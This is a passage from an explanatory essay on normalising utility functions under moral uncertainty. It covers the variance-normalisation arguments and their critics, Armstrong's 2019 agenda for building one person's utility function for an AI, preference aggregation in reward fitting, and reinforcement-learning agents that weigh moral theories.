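When p is small, the chance of a reversal is proportional to the gap between A and B under T. For example, suppose p is 0.01 and small leads for B have a probability density of 0.2 per unit. If the gap is 3, the chance of a reversal is about 0.006, and the expected gain under T is 3 × 0.006 = 0.018. If the gap is 6, the chance is about 0.012 and the expected gain is 0.072. Doubling the gap doubles both the chance of a reversal and its value, so the expected gain quadruples.

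Averaging over pairs of options therefore gives the average squared gap, which is twice the variance. Theories gain equally from a little more credence only if their variances are equal. If we count reversals but ignore their value, the average gap matters instead, which gives the mean difference rule. The authors prefer to include the value because, by utilitarian standards, a reversal over a pinprick matters far less than a reversal over whether a million people die. Measuring gains requires a unit, and they use the same normalised scale that the agent uses to choose.

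The proof needs five assumptions about the agent's prior beliefs:

- The probabilities of the combined function's possible values vary smoothly.
- The chance of a reversal per unit of added credence has a bound that is finite on average across decisions.
- Relabelling the options makes no difference to these probabilities.
- Almost every combination of values has a positive probability density.
- Whether an option is available is independent of which other options are available.

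The first two assumptions are technical and the other three express ignorance. The third is doubtful for real moral theories, which agree about a great deal. Gratuitous torture is wrong under nearly all of them, for instance. A theory on which torture is enormously bad has a large variance and so gets a smaller scale. This reduces its influence on questions where the theories really disagree, even though its influence is rarely needed to prevent torture. The fifth assumption excludes clones, since a clone is available exactly when the original is.

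The same calculation explains why honest reporting gives a voter the highest expected gain under Cotton-Barratt's conditions. If a voter has utility function u but reports f, the chance of reversing a pair depends on the gap in f, while the value of the reversal depends on the gap in u. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the covariance of f and u. Among reports with the same variance, an honest one has the highest covariance with u. The successful lie in the four-policy example has a correlation of 0.71 with the liar's real preferences, so a voter who knew nothing about the others would expect to gain 29% less from it than from honesty. Under min-max, the same voter should exaggerate, reporting 1 for every option above their average and 0 for every option below it. Real voters usually know something about each other, and this can make lying worthwhile under variance normalisation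 too.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that equalising variance is the best rule because it is the only one both arguments support. The voting argument provides most of the support, since the distance argument has to assume that squares are the right measure.

### One scale or many

A rule can set new scales for each decision, or one scale for all the decisions an agent might face. Setting them separately can make choices go round in a circle. Suppose three theories value three options as follows:

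| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every rule of this kind gives all three theories the same gap between them, so the option with more total credence behind it wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, because R and T rank it higher. C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, because R and S rank it higher. But A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, because S and T rank it higher, and this completes a cycle. If we instead normalise over all three options together, the theories need no rescaling, because they assign the same values in different orders. The expected values are then 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, so there is no cycle.

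The authors prefer a single scale for this reason, and because some decisions can then matter more than others within a theory. Whether to lie, for example, may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. They propose averaging the variance over all the sets of options the agent might face. This makes the rule much harder to use, because the agent needs some idea of where an option stands among all possible options. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which need not be a procedure anyone can follow.

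A single scale also needs a single measure over the options. If the agent used its current credences about which options it will face, the scales would change as it learned and made decisions. It might then have to choose A while knowing that it would afterwards wish it had chosen B. The paper instead uses the agent's fundamental prior, which is its credences before any evidence. This prior never changes, but it's not clear what it should be. On one view of probability it is just a psychological fact about the agent, and on another it is constrained by rules. Members of a group may also start with different priors. The paper's reply is that disagreements about probability already cause trouble for any method of combining people's preferences.

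A fixed prior doesn't solve the problem Wei Dai raised in the comments on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, because the agent would still set its scales before learning the size of the universe.

Armstrong's objection about irrelevant distinctions does not appear in the paper, but the paper's way of averaging avoids it in the split-world example if the agent chooses an action after seeing which world it is in. Each function then has a variance of 1 in decisions that arise half the time, so its average variance is 1/2. If a coin flip divides one kind of decision into two, each arising a quarter of the time, the average is still 1/2. The objection applies again if the agent chooses a complete policy in advance, as Armstrong assumed, because all the policies then belong to one decision. So the scales depend on whether we describe the agent as choosing once or many times, even when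 nothing else differs.

### Criticism since 2020

One criticism is that the rule can recommend plans that are worse according to every theory. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, starts with the approach of following the theory one believes most. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and will soon hear an argument that raises one of them to 60%. They must then choose between "up", worth 5 according to the theory that gained and 1 according to the other, and "down", worth 4 according to both. Following the favoured theory means always going up. Before the news, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under each theory, while always going down is worth 4.

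Gustafsson argues that the problem also affects variance normalisation. It clearly does if the agent sets the scales separately for each decision, since with two options the agent again follows the favoured theory. But the problem cannot arise if the agent fixes the scales once for all decisions and updates its credences in the usual way. The agent then maximises the same weighted sum throughout, and a plan that is worse under every theory always has a lower sum. This is another reason to fix the scales once.

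Changing the credences in other ways can cause a similar failure. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a class of methods with context-dependent credences violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the agent to prefer an action that every theory ranks higher. The result isn't specific to variance, and the 2020 arguments rely on the assumption that context does not change the credences in this way.

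In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Calvin Baker (2024) objects to equal say more directly. He accepts that statistical normalisation prevents theories with tiny credence and enormous stakes from dominating, but argues that it does so only by making decisions insensitive to stakes. In his example, an agent has one third credence in Kantianism and two thirds in utilitarianism, and can avoid slight awkwardness by lying. On Kantianism, telling the truth has value 10 and lying has value −100. On utilitarianism, the values are 1 and 2. The expected values are therefore 4 for telling the truth and −32 for lying. If we equalise the variances within this decision, the gap between the two options becomes the same size for both theories, and the agent lies because utilitarianism has the higher credence.

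With a single scale, Kantianism can treat this decision as more serious than most, but it cannot have higher stakes than utilitarianism overall. Supporters of equal say want this limit, so the disagreement is about whether a theory's overall stakes should ever count. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) also addresses domination by high-stakes theories, but its approach draws on methods for aggregating social welfare.

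Chapter 4 of *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and Ord's 2020 book with Krister Bykvist, draws heavily on the joint paper, but Baker reports that the book also defends a different way to compare moral theories, using a universal scale of value that many of them share. If there is such a scale, equalising variance may override true comparisons for the sake of fairness.

The variance rule also requires theories to specify how much better one option is than another. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* discusses theories that only rank options. For example, a theory might rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity first, giving $4,999 second and bombing a school third. It has no variance until someone assigns numbers to the ranks, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 would make the gap between the two donations as large as the gap between giving $4,999 and bombing the school. The paper questions whether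 anyone should believe a theory with so little structure, and suggests it is more plausible that a good theory assigns a range of values to some options. The theory's variance would then also be a range, and the rule would no longer determine a single scale.

Marcus Davis, who heads the research organisation Rethink Priorities, doubts that any current method deserves much confidence. In *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* (2025), he argues that confident claims about the best way to do good often depend on a particular approach to moral uncertainty, and that the evidence for these approaches is weak.

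## From scaling rules to a human's utility function

Armstrong needed a scaling rule for his own project of combining one person's preferences into a utility function that an AI could safely follow. He published a research agenda for the project in June 2019 and estimated at least a 10% chance that a safe AI could be built this way.

### The steps of the agenda

Armstrong builds a human's utility function from partial preferences, which are preferences inside a person's mental model that compare situations differing in one respect. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor, and avoiding an alley for fear of a mugging. He looks inside mental models because behaviour alone never establishes what an irrational agent prefers. Someone who loses at chess, for example, may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

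The plan has five steps:

1. Find the partial preferences and their weights, which measure how strongly the person holds them. Short hypothetical questions can help, provided they don't create the preference they are meant to find. Preferences about very unfamiliar situations get less weight.
2. Group similar preferences and generalise each group until it compares all possible worlds in that one respect. A fear of mugging might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere.
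3. Normalise the resulting utility functions.
4. Multiply each by its weight and add them.
5. Let meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, raise or lower the weights. Someone who wishes to be more generous would give more weight to generous preferences. To avoid loops, each meta-preference may refer only to those below it.

The fourth step is the same weighted sum as before, except that the weights are strength of feeling instead of credence. The scale chosen in the third step therefore affects how much a strongly held preference counts.

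Armstrong describes constructing this utility function rather than discovering it because he doesn't think people already have a complete one. Their preferences are contradictory, changeable and often undefined, and different assumptions about the same brain and behaviour give different values. He still wants a utility function because he expects it to stay stable when an agent modifies itself. He aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one. On this view, there is no true scale, so a normalisation rule can only be a way to make decisions without one.

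One commenter worried that if a single moral theory is true, the plan could devote only a small fraction of the universe's resources to it. Armstrong answered that he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular theory, but thought this very unlikely to happen.

Wei Dai doubted the second step. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one, and he didn't see how standard machine learning could work it out. He suggested learning how people reason about such questions when they do philosophy, and teaching an AI to do the same. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not do this in 2019, but he placed the difficulty earlier in the plan, in connecting the symbols in a person's head to things in the world. The difficulty also affects scaling, because every rule computes its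 divisor from a function's values across many options, and the divisor will be wrong if the function is generalised badly to those options.

### A rule fixed in advance

The agenda offers two routes for the normalising step: a principled rule chosen beforehand, or the trade-offs that people already make in their own mental models. Armstrong tried the first in a toy model in August 2019. In a world of a hundred people, n of them smile. One partial preference favours more smiles, and the other finds it creepy when nearly everyone smiles. He wrote them as

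u(n) = 2n − 100
v(n) = 0 up to n = 94, and 2·(94 − n) above that.

He chose mean-max normalisation, admitting that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. With equal weights, the sum rises slowly until 94 people smile and then drops steeply. The other four rules also pick 94. But they disagree about how weakly a person can hold the second preference before it stops affecting the choice and everyone smiles:

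| Rule | Divisor for u | Divisor for v | Weight of v, relative to u, below which everyone smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-max | 100 | 0.42 | 0.4% |
| Mean difference | 67.3 | 0.80 | 1.2% |
| Variance | 58.3 | 1.85 | 3.2% |
| Min-max | 200 | 12 | 6.0% |
| Min-mean | 100 | 11.58 | 11.6% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of about 28, so the choice of rule matters most for preferences that people hold weakly.

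Armstrong also used this post to defend the asymmetry that counted against mean-max earlier. He accepts that a function with one terrible world gets a larger scale than a function with one excellent world, because the first rules out only one world even when it dominates, while the second would rule out all but one. A commenter on *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) similarly suggested that, with ten functions, each could be allowed to veto up to a tenth of the actions, but none could be allowed to make one action overwhelmingly attractive. The critics of mean-max had asked for a reason to treat very good and very bad outliers differently, and this is one, though it depends on valuing compromise over equal influence.

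In January 2019 Armstrong had used min-max instead, in an example about population ethics. An imaginary person leans towards total utilitarianism, has some egalitarian preferences, remembers many good and bad cases from history and fiction, and likes simple theories. The AI predicts that this person would accept the mere addition argument, on which adding people with worthwhile lives doesn't make a world worse. But it also predicts that they would recoil from the repugnant conclusion, on which a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, happy one.

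The preference for simplicity then adds only part of its weight to total utilitarianism, because the mere addition argument doesn't persuade an egalitarian. Suppose the weights are 3 for the total view, 2 for equality, 4 for the remembered cases and 1 for simplicity. The total view has three fifths of the combined weight of the total view and equality, so it gains three fifths of the simplicity weight, or 0.6, and ends with 3.6. The remembered cases become a third utility function, which mostly favours the worst off. The AI maximises the weighted sum of the three, and Armstrong expects this to exclude worlds that do extremely well on one and terribly on the others.

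A weighted sum does not guarantee that. A commenter pointed out that if each function's value rises in proportion to the resources spent on it, the AI will spend everything on whichever function gives the best return. The commenter also imagined a thousand weak preferences, each supposed to stay between 0 and 1, with an error in one definition that lets its value reach a million. Min-max would remove that danger by shrinking the faulty function, but that function would then count for almost nothing in ordinary choices. Armstrong agreed with the general worry and thought a soft minimum would do better than a sum.

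Another objection was that min-max divides by the gap between the best and worst that can be achieved, without specifying by whom. The commenter suggested that taking over the whole universe might be eight billion times better than using one person's share of it for a total utilitarian, but only twice as good for a function with steeply diminishing returns. Armstrong clarified that he meant the best and worst that the person could achieve. But then the same AI would give different utility functions to two people who differ only in ability.

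In reply, Armstrong repeated his reading of min-max as the gain from replacing a nemesis, and added that this gain really is huge for someone about to program a powerful AI. This explains what the rule measures but not why a more capable person's values should be different, so the commenter's objection still seems valid.

The scales also depend on when the functions are normalised. Armstrong's example has one function that can gain 1 unit today and almost nothing afterwards, and another that gains 1 unit only if the person repeats the same action daily for ten years. Their ranges are equal now but will be very different in two days. His answer was to normalise once and never again. The commenter took the predictable regret as a sign that something was wrong with the idea, and preferred to keep options open. As an alternative, Armstrong mentioned turning each utility function into concrete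 examples and measuring how strongly the person approves of them, but this would reproduce people's insensitivity to large numbers.

### The person's own trade-offs

The second route is for the AI to copy how people actually trade one preference against another, which avoids having to choose a rule. Armstrong proposed this in a short post on exchange rates between preferences. The AI would consider hypothetical situations in which some of the person's preferences are more satisfied than others, record the exchange rate in each, and fit a general formula that smooths out the noise. Meta-preferences would constrain the formula in situations far from ordinary life.

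Armstrong came to this because a single method of combination didn't suit every preference. He values reducing both existential risk and poverty, and is content to work only on whichever gives the greater benefit. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, but would complain if he ended up never doing one of them. For preferences like these, about the sort of person one wants to be, he suggested a smoothmin, a soft minimum that protects the worst-served preference. For two equally weighted functions G and R it is

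smoothmin = (G·e^(−G) + R·e^(−R)) / (e^(−G) + e^(−R)).

Suppose one plan scores 6 on generosity and 0 on reading, and another scores 2.5 on both. The weighted sum is 6 for the first plan and 5 for the second, so maximising it means giving up reading. Maximising the smoothmin instead leads to the balanced plan, which has a smoothmin of 2.5, compared with 0.01 for the first.

With a smoothmin, however, adding a constant to a utility function can change the choice. If we add 6 to reading in both plans, the smoothmins become 6 and 2.51, and the recommendation reverses. Armstrong recognised that a smoothmin needs a natural zero for each preference as well as a weight, and thought the person's idea of the status quo could supply that zero. Changing the common unit can also change the choice. Dividing all the original values by 100 makes the smoothmins 0.029 and 0.025, which again favours the unbalanced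 plan. A smoothmin therefore requires more information from the person than any of the five rules, and exchange rates are one possible source.

The equal-dollar rule from the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* is a crude version of the same approach. For theories indifferent to money, its proposer suggested using a small sliver of everything a person owns instead. The rule has the same sign error as the proposal to measure from the agent's final policy, so a theory with diminishing returns can lose all its money. Suppose two theories have credences of 0.4 and 0.6, start with $50 each, and value money logarithmically. If the agent equalises the value of a dollar between them and then maximises the weighted sum, the first theory gets $40. Repeating the calculation gives it $30.77, then $22.86, and eventually nothing.

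With equal credences, any starting division stays the same, because the rule chooses scales that make the current division look optimal. This makes the rule useless for settling a dispute between moral theories. It makes more sense for learning one person's values, because how someone already divides their money is evidence of how they weigh their preferences. Armstrong's earlier objection still applies, since current spending shows exchange rates only near the present situation.

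### Combining different people

Armstrong's agenda covers only one person's utility function. He remarked that we could put different people's utility functions on some semi-plausible scale and add them, but he left that question out of the project. In a separate post he noted that simple addition might give a majority excessive power, especially since many preferences are about how other people live. One remedy is to remove every preference about others, but this would also remove most preferences about society and culture. He was more favourable to removing only preferences for other people's suffering. Punishment could remain as a deterrent or as something owed to a victim. He acknowledged that the boundary is hard to draw, because wanting high status is difficult to separate from wanting others to have low status.

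Normalisation can't remove cruel preferences. Suppose nine people enjoy tormenting a tenth, and the only options are to torment him or leave him alone. With two options, all five rules give everyone the same scale, so torment wins by nine to one. The rules depend only on the size of a preference, while Armstrong's proposal concerns its content. The order of removing preferences and normalising also matters. If a person has only a cruel preference and a mild liking for tea, removing the cruel preference before normalising scales the liking for tea up to full strength.

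Even when nobody has cruel preferences, choosing a scale means choosing how to be fair. Economists call adding people's utilities after min-max normalisation "relative utilitarianism", and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists six earlier works that derive it from axioms. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that relative utilitarianism and the Nash rule, which maximises the product of people's gains, both add comparable utilities but use different units. A group can learn from the formal results what each unit implies, but it still has to choose one.

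A common scale also doesn't determine how much weight each utility function should get. *APPA* (2026), a method for training language models on feedback from several groups, keeps every group's reward between 0 and 1 and then gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far.

Standard training on human feedback involves a hidden choice of this kind. Developers fit one reward function to many people's choices between pairs of answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that this gives too little weight to people with strong preferences, if the aim is to maximise average utility. Someone who strongly dislikes an answer can do no more than reject it every time. Suppose 70% of people value an answer at 1, 30% value it at −10, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The answer's average value is −2.3, but in the usual model of noisy choice people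 pick it about 51% of the time, so its fitted reward is positive.

Their alternative fits only which option the majority prefers in each pair. In simulations with artificial personas based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, and the angle between the estimated and true preferences from 63° to 41°. The proof assumes that individual preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. They are not in the 70–30 example, where the new method also picks the wrong answer. The comparison between people depends on another assumption, that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, so a person who chooses very consistently counts as having a lot at stake.

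### Agents that learn under moral uncertainty

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, gave an early demonstration of variance normalisation in a learning agent. They trained agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent intervenes. The utilitarian theory counted every harm, while the deontological theory counted only harms the agent caused. They wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence rather than the size of its numbers, a goal much like equal say.

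In their variance voting, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the future value according to theory i of taking action a in state s. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ·Qᵢ(s, a)/σᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the credence and σᵢ² is the variance across actions, averaged over the states the agent meets. In Nash voting, each theory instead has a representative with a fixed budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the representatives learn to compete.

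When the only options were to divert the trolley into one person or let it hit X people, Nash voting followed the theory with the higher credence, however large X was, because each theory's representative used its whole voting budget. When the agent faced two such problems in a row and did not know the second in advance, the representatives saved some votes for higher stakes. Variance voting responded to X even with one problem, because its scale was based on many states.

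A second environment added a compromise:

| Theory | Push a large man | Divert into two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting never chose to divert, apart from minor training artefacts, because diverting was not the top-ranked option under either theory. Variance voting chose this option when the credences in the two theories were close.

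Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button to the first problem, with a value of −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. Pressing it is the worst option under both theories. Suppose X is 5, the credence in utilitarianism is 60%, and the theories are normalised over this decision alone. Without the button, the agent diverts the trolley. With it, the standard deviations of the two theories' values are 140 and 4.5, so saving four people counts for 0.6 × 4/140 = 0.017, causing one harm counts for 0.4 × 1/4.5 = 0.089, and the agent does nothing. This is the failure of independence that Armstrong accepted in every rule, but here it means that four more people come to harm. Nash voting passed this test, though its training was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman could have deleted the button, but saw no general way to find and remove every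 irrelevant option.

Ecoffet and Lehman kept the credences fixed. Szabo and Modgil argue in *Accounting for Context* that they should vary with the situation and even with the action. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either a patient or a store of insulin. It has too little time to predict how many people will need the insulin, so it should trust its utilitarian estimate less for that action. Varying credences by action leads to the violation of the weak Pareto principle mentioned earlier. Suppose two theories value one action at 10 and 2 and another at 6 and 1. With equal credences, the first action wins. If unreliable predictions cut the first theory's credence to a tenth for the first action only, and the credences are rescaled to add up to one, that action is worth 2.7 and the other 3.5, so the agent picks the second action even though both theories rank it lower.

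Equalising variance has since been used to train language models, usually across reward functions rather than people or moral theories. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) builds on GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a prompt, adds up each answer's rewards and reinforces the answers that score above average. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding makes both correlations 0.71.

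They tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and it eventually stopped writing Japanese. With separate scaling, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. A language model judge preferred the result to the original model's translation 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used a similar method for image generation and raised its two rewards by 10.5% and 3.5%.

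These results show that equal variance can stop one reward from dominating another, but not that the rewards deserve equal influence. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) rejects separate scaling because it changes the weights the designers chose and can change which answer ranks highest. That system adds the rewards before scaling them, and it sets a minimum for the divisor on tasks the model already does well. Without that minimum, when all the answers are nearly equal, a trivial difference would matter as much as a large one. The same problem arose for moral theories when the agent set a new scale for each decision.

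Armstrong later turned to what he calls concept extrapolation, which he discussed in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022). It means extending an AI's concepts sensibly to unfamiliar situations, such as deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. This is close to the second step of the 2019 agenda, the one Dai had doubted. In an example from the agenda, someone who prefers "natural" products may care about health, tradition or pollution, and these may no longer go together in an unfamiliar world. Until the AI determines which of these the preference follows in that world, it has no complete utility function to normalise.
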